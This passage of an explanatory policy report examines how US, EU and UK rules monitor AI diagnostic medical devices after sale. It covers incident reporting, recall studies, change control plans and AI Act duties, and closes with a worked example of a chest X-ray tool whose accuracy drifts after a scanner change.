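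The regulation's definition of a risk to health includes temporary or reversible harm, so under a strict reading manufacturers would have to report many accuracy updates. But the manufacturer makes the initial decision about whether to report a correction. If it decides not to, it must keep a record, which the FDA may not see until an inspection.

### The quality-system rule and ordered studies

Since 2 February 2026, manufacturers have had to follow a new quality-system rule that adopts the international standard ISO 13485. The FDA considers the standard's requirements substantially similar to the old ones. Under the rule, a company must evaluate every complaint about a device's safety or performance and decide whether it is reportable.

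The Medical Device Manufacturers Association lists the duties that bear on monitoring: companies must gather feedback, handle complaints, control faulty products and make improvements, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. These duties would help if several hospitals complained about false alarms, but they help less with missed cases, which lead to complaints only if someone discovers them. The standard sets no schedule for remeasuring a model's sensitivity and no minimum sensitivity that it must maintain at each hospital. Complaint handling is also among the most common problems that inspectors have recorded under the new rule, RAPS reports.

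The FDA has a stronger power over individual products under Section 522 of the federal device law. It can order a manufacturer to study a moderate- or high-risk device already on sale if the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health. The regulation defines this surveillance as "active, systematic, scientifically valid" collection and analysis of data (eCFR). Such an order could require radiologists to re-read a random sample of the scans that software called normal. But the agency needs a reason to issue an order, and it may wait a long time if it relies on incident reports to provide one.

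### Conditions for autonomous retinal systems

When the FDA authorises the first device of a new type, it can set special controls, which are conditions that later devices of the same type must also meet. It set the controls for retinal diagnostic software when it authorised IDx-DR in 2018, and they are in section 886.1100 of its regulations.

They require the manufacturer to measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values under the expected conditions of use, and to test how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. The manufacturer must provide training in taking good photographs and show how the training affects users' performance. It must also write a protocol describing how large a technical change would have to be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The label must warn that the software does not screen for other diseases and that patients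 need follow-up care.

These conditions are sensible. The warning about other diseases, for example, is relevant to patients like those in the 2018 trial who had signs of glaucoma but a negative result for retinopathy. But the manufacturer can meet nearly all the conditions before it sells any systems, and none requires it to report how many photographs each clinic fails to take properly or to find out what later happened to patients with negative results. Because most of these patients are tested in doctors' offices, which have no reporting duty, the FDA has no reliable way to learn how many cases the software misses in ordinary use.

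The FDA can attach stricter conditions to an authorisation. In January 2024 it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps family doctors assess suspicious skin lesions, and required the company to keep testing it after it went on sale, in patient groups that had few melanomas in the original studies. A similar requirement would make even more sense for a system whose negative results no clinician checks.

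### What the FDA's database contains

The FDA publishes incident reports in a database called MAUDE. In February 2026, Reuters published *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Its reporters had searched MAUDE for products on the FDA's list of AI devices, which then had 1,357 entries, and found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of these, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

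That is about one report per device in nearly five years, which is very low if the database is supposed to capture diagnostic errors. If a single retinal product with a sensitivity of 87% screened 100,000 people, a tenth of whom had the disease, it would miss 1,300 cases. Many of those misses would not cause a serious injury, so nobody would have to report them. But the comparison shows that a low number of reports is not evidence that errors are rare.

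The count could also overstate harm from AI. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and warns that reports often lack detail and cannot establish blame. Many listed devices are machines with an AI feature, so a report may concern a faulty cable or screen. But the other 1,286 reports are not necessarily about hardware, because a hospital that sees only a wrong result may not know to mention the algorithm.

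Reuters' most striking example, the TruDi Navigation System, guides instruments during sinus surgery and does not diagnose disease. The FDA received eight reports about it in roughly the three years before the company added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. The number of operations is unknown, so heavier use could account for part of the rise in reports. Two patients who had strokes are suing, and the system's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the device or its AI caused any injury.

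Reports about Medtronic's implanted heart monitors bear more directly on diagnosis. At least 16 claimed that the monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some. It declined to explain each case fully. An outside reader can't tell from the database how many of the 16 reports reflect errors by the monitors.

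Cohen (2025) assessed the database more systematically, using reports on about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, and concluded that the existing system is insufficient to properly assess the safety and effectiveness of such devices.

The FDA may also have fewer people to follow up the reports it receives. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's imaging and software unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. These scientists had tested whether models' performance deteriorated over time. A digital health policy unit of around 30 people lost about a third of its staff. The health department's spokesman said that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other products and continues to recruit.

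### How often companies recall AI devices

Recalls are firmer evidence than incident reports because a company has accepted that something needs correcting. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3%, in 182 recall events. The researchers counted each combination of a recall number and a device as one event, so a single fault could count as several events.

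Diagnostic or measurement errors were the largest category, with 109 of the 182 events. The category does not distinguish a model that misses tumours from a sensor that measures inaccurately.

Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) occurred within a year of the device's clearance. Companies recalled 3.4% of the devices in their first year. The 43% may exaggerate how early recalls tend to come, because many AI devices were new, and a device cleared in early 2024 could not yet have had a late recall.

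The study's survival analysis, which accounts for different lengths of follow-up, still shows that recalls came early. An estimated 3.4% of devices have a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. The risk of a first recall therefore falls from about 3.4% in the first year to less than 1% a year in the fourth and fifth. Either serious faults tend to appear soon after launch, or companies look for them most carefully then.

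Companies can take years to finish a recall. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recall events were unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

### Whether missing clinical evidence predicts recalls

If devices without clinical testing are recalled more often, the FDA could prevent some faults by asking for better evidence before sale. It could ask for much more than it has so far. *Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) describes a study by researchers in Bern of 903 devices on the FDA's list. Only 505 of them (55.9%) had a clinical performance study when the agency authorised them. For almost a quarter of the devices, the manufacturer stated that it had done no such study. Of the studies that did exist, only 28.7% gave information on subgroups by sex and 23.2% by age.

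Two studies have tested the link with recalls. The second, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), also comes from Bern and follows 903 devices authorised up to August 2024.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Devices compared | No reported clinical validation against some | No information on clinical studies against published studies |
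| Result | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high | Rate of recall 1.39 times as high |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

Lee's result is fairly strong. Ren's is in the same direction, but its interval includes 1, so the data are also compatible with missing evidence having no effect. Ren nevertheless concludes in the abstract that missing information was associated with a higher chance of recall. With only 43 recalled devices, the study was unlikely to give a precise answer. The difference was larger for devices already flagged in a separate surveillance tool. Their recall rate was 4.28 times as high, but the interval ran from 1.01 to 13.10.

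Neither study can show that testing prevents faults, because a company that runs a clinical study may also be more careful in other ways or sell a simpler product. Recalls also depend on whether anyone finds the fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of the recall events. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors for fast launches may explain this. Large companies may also receive more complaints because they sell to more hospitals, while a model that misses cancers at a few small clinics may never be recalled.

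The drops in accuracy from one hospital or group of patients to another are reason enough, even without recalls, to test a model on patients before selling it. Very few of those drops would have led to a recall.

### Predetermined change control plans

US device rules are designed for products that change little after authorisation. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a significant change. This discourages frequent updates, including ones that would restore a model's accuracy after a hospital changes its scanners.

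Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can change a device without a new application if the change stays within the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The plan has to describe the changes in advance and explain how the manufacturer will assess them, and it includes performance requirements and rules on labelling or notifying users. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

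Suppose a company sells mammography software and expects hospitals to upgrade their X-ray machines. Its plan allows it to reset the software's threshold using 5,000 local images if the software then finds at least 90% of the known cancers and flags no more than 15% of women. After an upgrade, the share of women flagged jumps from 11% to 30%, and the company resets the threshold within days. If no threshold had met both conditions, the change would have fallen outside the plan and the company would have had to apply to the FDA.

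How much this protects patients depends on the test in the plan. At six cancers per 1,000 women, the 5,000 images contain about 30 cancers. If the software finds 27 of them, it passes, but its true sensitivity could be from about 74% to 97%. A regulator reviewing a plan should therefore check the number of confirmed cases as closely as the required percentage.

A plan also covers only changes to the software itself. It lets the company respond quickly to a scanner upgrade but does not by itself ensure that anyone notices the upgrade. It does not appear to remove the duty to report corrections, since the exemptions in the reporting regulation do not mention such plans. If a company resets a threshold because its software has been missing cancers, it should still tell the FDA within 10 working days.

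### The 2025 draft guidance and the dispute over monitoring

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance covering the whole life of AI devices. It recommended that manufacturers describe in their applications how they would monitor performance after sale. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 briefing covers the final guidance on change control plans but does not mention a final version of this draft. A final version would still only recommend monitoring, because FDA guidance does not bind companies.

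In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, including how to detect drift. It received more than 100 comments by the December deadline, and MedTech Dive reported wide disagreement among them.

Manufacturers oppose any new general requirement. AdvaMed, their largest lobbying group, argued that "duplicative or prescriptive" rules could harm safety and innovation, and that no single approach suits every device. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said that locked models may carry lower risk and need no monitoring after sale.

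AdvaMed reasonably argues that a program for measuring heart volumes and one that discharges patients with skin lesions need different checks. The argument about locked models is much weaker. Mia was locked, yet its recall rate tripled in Grampian because the X-ray machines had changed. A locked model cannot adapt to such a change, so it may need monitoring more than a model that the manufacturer updates often.

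Hospitals agree that someone should monitor the devices but want manufacturers to do it. The American Hospital Association asked for monitoring requirements that increase with a device's risk, from occasional revalidation to continuous surveillance, and said that small rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor devices themselves. The American College of Surgeons also wants vendors to do the monitoring.

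The hospital association also wants incident reports to cover risks specific to AI. According to RAPS, it complained that the reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. This somewhat overstates the problem, since the FDA's forms also have more detailed codes. Better categories would help researchers sort the reports, but hospitals still couldn't report drift they hadn't noticed.

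Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, pointed out that patients may experience an error as extra visits, extra tests or an unexplained change of plan, which the usual measures don't capture. Dan Noyes, who works on AI in healthcare and has a chronic illness, wanted patients to know when AI has played a part in their care and when a model has changed. That knowledge could help detect errors as well as improve trust. For example, a woman who knows that only software read her scan can say so if another doctor finds a tumour.

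The hospitals' proposal is fairer than the manufacturers', but a manufacturer needs the hospitals' records of later diagnoses to count missed cases. A workable rule would have to require the manufacturer to pay for and run the monitoring, and the hospital to supply the outcome data.

The FDA may need new powers to impose such a rule. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the changes in law it needs to oversee AI devices. Congress then required the agency to report on whether it needs more authority over the devices' performance and safety after deployment. The report was due in February 2026, 90 days after the agency's 2026 budget became law. The Congressional Research Service described the requirement in June but mentioned no findings.

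### Decision-support software outside the device rules

These duties apply only to software that is legally a medical device. The law excludes some software that supports a health professional's decisions, if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals such as heart traces, or software that gives advice directly to patients.

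On 6 January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exclusion. Earlier guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of several options. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Goodman and Morgan expect that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses could reach clinics without FDA review.

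A company might sell three products built on the same language model. The first analyzes a doctor's notes and suggests a diagnosis, with reasons, and may well fall outside the device rules. The second analyzes chest X-rays and remains a device. The third interprets symptoms for patients at home, so it does not qualify for the exclusion for software used by health professionals, although the company may argue that it only provides general information.

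If the first product misleads a doctor, the company has no duty under the device rules to report the harm, investigate it or tell the FDA about a correction. The exclusion rests on the assumption that the doctor will catch the error. But in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who could judge ChatGPT's suggestions for themselves still did worse when they were wrong.

### Tests that laboratories develop themselves

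A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. The FDA long chose not to enforce most device rules against these tests. On 6 May 2024, it published a rule to bring them under its control. The FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests* explains the rule to small companies. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025, before its main requirements took effect, and the FDA restored the earlier wording of its regulations that September.

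Federal laboratory standards, which another agency enforces, still apply. They cover staff, quality control and whether a test measures what it should, but they do not require anyone to review a new test's diagnostic accuracy before patients receive results.

A hospital laboratory could therefore train a model on its own blood results and use it as part of such a test, without FDA review or a manufacturer's duty to report missed cases. A company that sold the same test to other laboratories would need authorisation, as the maker of the TriVerity sepsis test did. This difference has some justification, because a laboratory that builds a model on its own patients avoids much of the dataset shift that comes from moving a model between hospitals. But it may have too few cases to detect a fall in sensitivity, and no other users to notice the same fault.

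### Duties under anti-discrimination and transparency rules

Hospitals have few federal duties to test the models they use. One comes from section 92.210 of the health department's 2024 anti-discrimination rule, which applies to organisations that receive federal health funding. The section forbids discrimination through tools that support patient care decisions. Since May 2025 it has also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

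The duty to identify tools works for a risk calculator that asks for the patient's race, but works poorly for image models. Gichoya and colleagues found that models can infer race from an X-ray alone. Chest X-ray models can also miss more disease in Black patients without having race as an input. A hospital could list every tool with a race variable and still overlook these models. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to them, but the hospital would have to compare error rates between groups to know there was a problem.

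Since January 2025, another federal rule has required companies that supply certified electronic record systems to show users 31 items of information about the predictive tools they provide. These include the data used to develop a tool, its measured accuracy and fairness, and whether anyone has validated it externally. The rule does not require hospitals to test the tools, and it sets no minimum accuracy. Still, with such a list for Epic's first sepsis model, a hospital could have asked how Epic defined sepsis before choosing an alert threshold.

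In December 2025 the federal office for health technology policy proposed removing this requirement as part of a wider reduction in its certification rules. A hospital that buys a predictive tool would be wise to ask for the same information in its contract, along with the results from each new version.

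## European Union and United Kingdom: monitoring duties after sale

A manufacturer that sells a diagnostic model in the European Union must actively collect data on the model's performance throughout its lifetime, a more general duty than any in US rules. But the manufacturer largely decides which data to collect, so a fall in sensitivity can still go unnoticed.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, sets out the duty to monitor medical devices after sale and the related reports.

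### Risk class and surveillance plan

The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and class III, as DERM is, if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Products in class IIa or above need certification before sale from a notified body, an organisation (often a private company) that a member state has designated to assess devices. The risk class also determines how often the manufacturer must report on the product and who reviews the reports.

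Before sale, the manufacturer writes a surveillance plan. The plan must explain how the company will gather information, which indicators and limits it will use to reassess the device's risks, and how it will recognise an increase in incidents.

A good plan for retinal software might require specialists to re-read a random 2% of negative results every quarter, and call for an investigation if estimated sensitivity fell below 85%. A weak plan might rely on complaints and published studies, which would probably miss a slow decline in sensitivity. The notified body can object to a weak plan, but the regulation does not specifically require anyone to re-read negative results.

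### Periodic safety reports

The manufacturer summarises what it has learned in a periodic safety report, at least once a year for classes IIb and III and every two years for class IIa. The report includes sales figures and an estimate of how many people the device is used on, so a reader can compare incidents with use. For class III devices, the notified body evaluates the report, and authorities can see the evaluation. Manufacturers of most other devices make the report available to the notified body, and to authorities only on request.

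A slow decline can go unnoticed in these reports even when the manufacturer collects good data. Suppose sensitivity starts at 90% and falls by two percentage points a year, and the company confirms 300 cases of disease each year. The margin of error on one year's figure is about 3.4 points, so a company that compares each year only with the previous one can dismiss every fall as chance. If it compares each year with the original 90% instead, the third year's 86% is outside the margin.

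### Serious incidents and their deadlines

The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025) notes that, under the regulation, an incident can be either a malfunction or a "deterioration" in a device's performance. A fall in sensitivity can therefore be an incident in itself. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly led, or might lead, to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health.

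Article 87 gives the manufacturer these deadlines, counted from the day it becomes aware of the incident:

| Event | Deadline for reporting to the authority |
|---|---|
| Serious public health threat | 2 days |
| Death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A company that is unsure whether it must report an incident has to report it anyway. The reporting deadline is shorter than the usual 30 days in the United States, but it runs only from when the company learns of the incident. The EU regulation requires member states to encourage hospitals and patients to report, but any obligation to do so comes from national law.

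A manufacturer could also dispute whether it must report a single missed diagnosis. The reporting duty excludes expected side-effects that the manufacturer has documented and quantified, according to Medical Device HQ's *Article 87*. A missed tumour is not a side-effect in the ordinary sense, but the manufacturer could argue that one miss is not a "deterioration" in a product with a stated sensitivity of 98%. Such reports will reveal a slow fall in performance only if people discover several misses and connect them.

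### Trend reports and laboratory tests

Article 88 contains the duty best suited to a slow decline in performance. A manufacturer must report any statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if the increase could substantially change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The manufacturer compares the number of incidents with the frequency predicted in its technical documentation, so the baseline stays fixed as performance declines. The article sets no deadline in days, and the manufacturer still needs a way to find the missed cases.

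The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sets parallel rules for laboratory tests, with classes A to D. Its trend-reporting duty fits diagnostic errors better, because it expressly covers a significant increase in erroneous results compared with the test's stated performance. If the sensitivity of a model that reads blood results fell from a stated 95% to 88%, the manufacturer would clearly have to report the drop once it had the data. The manufacturer of a model that reads scans must first accept that missed diagnoses count as incidents. The difference is hard to justify, since missing a cancer on a scan is no less dangerous to the patient than missing one in a blood sample.

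European hospitals that develop tests for their own use must also review experience from clinical use and correct problems. US device rules do not require this of hospital laboratories.

### The AI Act's dates for medical devices

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI devices that need a notified body's assessment, a group that covers most diagnostic software. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Omnibus keeps medical devices in Section A of the Act's Annex I, so the high-risk rules apply to them directly. It moved only machinery to Section B, where most of those rules apply through the law for the product's sector.

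| Part of the Act | When it applies to medical devices |
|---|---|
| Staff training in AI (Article 4) | Since February 2025, with a softer duty since July 2026 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | 2 August 2028 |
| Hospitals' duties (Article 26) | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring plan and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until 2 August 2028 |

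The Omnibus delays the provision that classifies medical devices as high-risk. It does not delay Articles 72 and 73, but those articles apply only to high-risk systems, so the most natural reading is that device manufacturers do not have to comply with either article before August 2028.

Many products will stay outside the new duties even then. A system first sold before August 2028 is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new copies of the same model. A company could therefore sell a 2027 version to another hospital in 2032 without meeting the high-risk rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which would include systems for public hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities. The exemption also gives companies a reason to keep an old design even when a new one would be more accurate.

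The Commission must also adopt rules by August 2027 that limit some of the Act's requirements where device law already gives equal protection. These limits could affect Article 14, but not hospitals' duties under Article 26.

### What hospitals and manufacturers will have to do

Article 26 requires a hospital to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The hospital must use and monitor the system according to its instructions for use. If the hospital has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the manufacturer and the authority without undue delay and suspend use of the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the manufacturer immediately, then the authority. In draft guidance, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

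This reporting duty fills a gap in the device regulation, which does not itself require hospitals to report. But if the instructions do not mention re-reading normal scans, the hospital can meet its monitoring duty without re-reading them. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them. That is too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may take three years to appear. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to find out which version of the software read the scan.

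Article 26 also requires hospitals to tell people about an AI system, but only if its use is listed in Annex III. That list does not include a system just because it is a medical device, so if software alone reads a patient's X-ray, the patient may have no right under this article to know.

Under Article 72, the manufacturer must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. activeMind.legal's *Article 72* explains that the manufacturer can include this monitoring in its existing device surveillance plan if doing so gives equal protection. The Omnibus replaced a planned binding template with a requirement that the Commission publish guidance, including a template, by September 2027. The article may therefore add little to the device rules unless the guidance calls for evidence on negative results.

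Article 73 adds even less reporting of missed diagnoses, because manufacturers of medical devices will use it only to report infringements of fundamental rights. Physical harm stays under the device regulation. A model that missed more disease in one ethnic group might have to be reported if the difference amounted to unlawful discrimination. The Omnibus lets hospitals use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for such differences where strictly necessary, but does not require them to.

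### Can someone oversee a system without reading each case?

Vara presents its site monitoring as the continuous human oversight that the Act requires, although no radiologist reads the scans that its software clears. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, partly supports this argument. It requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively while it is in use, through measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It requires a human check of each result only for remote biometric identification, not for diagnostic devices. Two people must normally confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it.

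Other parts of the article are harder to reconcile with leaving scans unread. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation", but someone who never sees a case has no reason to reverse its result. This requirement applies only as far as it is "appropriate and proportionate", so a manufacturer could argue that the power to stop the whole system is enough. Overseers must also be able to detect unexpected performance, but recall rates and cancer detection rates provide little information about unread scans.

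Supervision of the whole system can therefore probably satisfy Article 14, but only if the overseers have the authority to stop the system and get evidence about cases no human has read, for example by having a random sample re-read. Automatic return to human reading does not replace this supervision, because it is not oversight by a person. Vara's certification does not show whether such supervision is enough, because Article 14 will not apply to medical devices for nearly two more years.

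### The proposed revision of the device rules

The rules set by the Omnibus may change again. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed revising both device regulations to simplify them and reduce their burden on companies. Article 4 of the proposal would move medical devices and laboratory tests to Section B, where machinery now is, so Articles 14, 26, 72 and 73 would no longer apply to them directly.

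Lawmakers would have to write any of these protections they wanted to keep into the device rules. For machinery, the Omnibus requires the Commission to carry over the substance of Articles 14, 72 and 73, but does not list Article 26. If lawmakers treated medical devices the same way, the hospitals' new duties could be dropped before they took effect.

CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, has proposed an amendment to that article and favours further guidance "without changing current frameworks". Open Legal Blog Archive's *Medical devices* (2026) listed the proposal as pending in March. After the May agreement on the Omnibus, Taylor Wessing still expected the revision to settle how the two sets of rules fit together (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, 2026).

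### Great Britain's surveillance rules

Great Britain has had its own surveillance regulations since 16 June 2025, while Northern Ireland follows the EU device rules. The British regulations also require a surveillance plan, periodic reports and trend reports, and set the same deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for serious incidents. Manufacturers report to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The British regulations apply to products with either a CE mark or the British equivalent.

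These duties fall on manufacturers. Clinicians and patients can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, but many clinicians do not know that it covers AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. That finding comes from 761 responses to a call for evidence by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up. In every group of respondents, at least 77% said liability law was insufficient or had significant gaps. People who answer such a call probably have stronger views than most, but clinicians' lack of awareness alone would reduce reporting.

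The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test AI devices under the regulator's supervision and both sides look for problems that current rules handle badly. Its pilot included a service from the company Newton's Tree for detecting drift in AI products across hospitals. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that applications for a third phase opened in October 2026, with test themes based on the National Commission's recommendations.

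### What the National Commission recommended

The National Commission published 44 recommendations in September 2026. They include change control plans like those in the United States, clearer routes for reporting and sharing performance data, and contracts that specify the duties of manufacturers and healthcare providers, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) adds staged authorisation, in which a hospital could use a product under controlled conditions while the company gathers more evidence.

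Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* also lists continuous monitoring, powers to withdraw approval from products that stop working well, and penalties for developers. Patients could gain a right to know when AI is involved in their care. Such a right would go further than Article 26 and might help expose errors.

The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, told the BBC that AI products need different rules because "they learn, they adapt, they drift". Locked models, which do not learn in use, can also drift, so new rules would have to require checks after changes at the hospital as well as after software updates.

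The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. The MHRA has named ten priorities for the next year, including stronger checks after sale, but these do not immediately change the law, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026).

### A chest X-ray tool after a scanner change

In an invented example, a company first sells a chest X-ray tool in 2026. A hospital uses it to report clearly normal X-rays without a radiologist, in an EU country that allows this. The hospital takes 2,000 chest X-rays a month, of which 100 show a serious abnormality. The tool clears about 600 a month and, at its stated sensitivity of 98%, misses two of the 100 abnormal ones. On 1 March 2027 the hospital installs a new X-ray machine, and the misses double to four a month.

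The number of X-rays the tool clears rises only from about 600 to 602, so nobody notices. If the company's surveillance plan tracks the model of X-ray machine recorded in each image file, the company can find the change the same day and test the tool on the new images. The company would have nothing to investigate if the plan relied on complaints.

On 20 July a man returns with a persistent cough, and a CT scan shows advanced lung cancer. A radiologist looks back at his March X-ray and sees the tumour that the tool missed. The hospital tells the company the same day. If the delay has made a treatable cancer incurable, the company should treat this as an unanticipated serious deterioration and report it by 30 July. The deadline for another kind of serious incident would be 4 August. If the company is unsure whether this was one of the ordinary misses in its stated 2% miss rate, it still has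 to report.

The company must then investigate. If it finds that the new machine has shifted the scores and decides to change the threshold, that change is a field safety corrective action. The company must tell the authority before making the change, unless it is too urgent to wait. It must also warn other hospitals that use the same machine.

By then the tool has cleared about 2,800 X-rays since 1 March, including about 18 with a serious abnormality. Changing the threshold does not help those patients. A radiologist could re-read all the cleared X-rays in about 47 hours, at a minute per image, but the device rules do not expressly require anyone to do this.

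If nobody had looked back at the man's X-ray, detection would have depended on the trend report. If every miss were known, the company would see 12 in three months instead of the expected six, which would happen by chance only about one time in 50. If only one miss in five were discovered, collecting the same evidence would take 15 months. If the company pooled the results of 20 similar hospitals, the count would rise only from 40 to 42 a month. Even if every miss were known, that increase would typically take more than two years to become statistically significant.

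In Great Britain a suitably trained person, such as a radiologist or a reporting radiographer, must evaluate every X-ray, so the tool could only draft reports. If these readers caught half of its misses, they would correct one draft a month before the change and two a month after it. A hospital that recorded these corrections would have some warning before any patient returned with cancer, although two a month is a weak signal. The company's reporting deadlines would be the same as in the EU.

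This table compares the current duties with those for a similar tool first sold in the EU after August 2028, assuming devices are still in Section A.

| Task | EU device rules now | Added by the AI Act | Great Britain now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the effect of the new machine | Company, through its surveillance plan | Hospital must monitor use and ensure that the images it supplies suit the tool | Company, through its surveillance plan |
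| Tell the company about the missed tumour | Depends on national law | Hospital, immediately | Hospital can report, but the surveillance rules do not oblige it to |
| Report to the authority | Company, within 10 or 15 days | Hospital also, immediately | Company, within 10 or 15 days |
| Stop using the tool | Company or authority may order it | Hospital, if it has reason to see a risk | Company or authority may order it |
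| Re-read X-rays already cleared | No express duty | No express duty | No express duty |

Of the duties in the table, only the AI Act's duty concerning images would require the hospital to act on 1 March, before the tool had missed a case. Hospitals could adopt this duty now by testing their diagnostic software whenever they install a new scanner.
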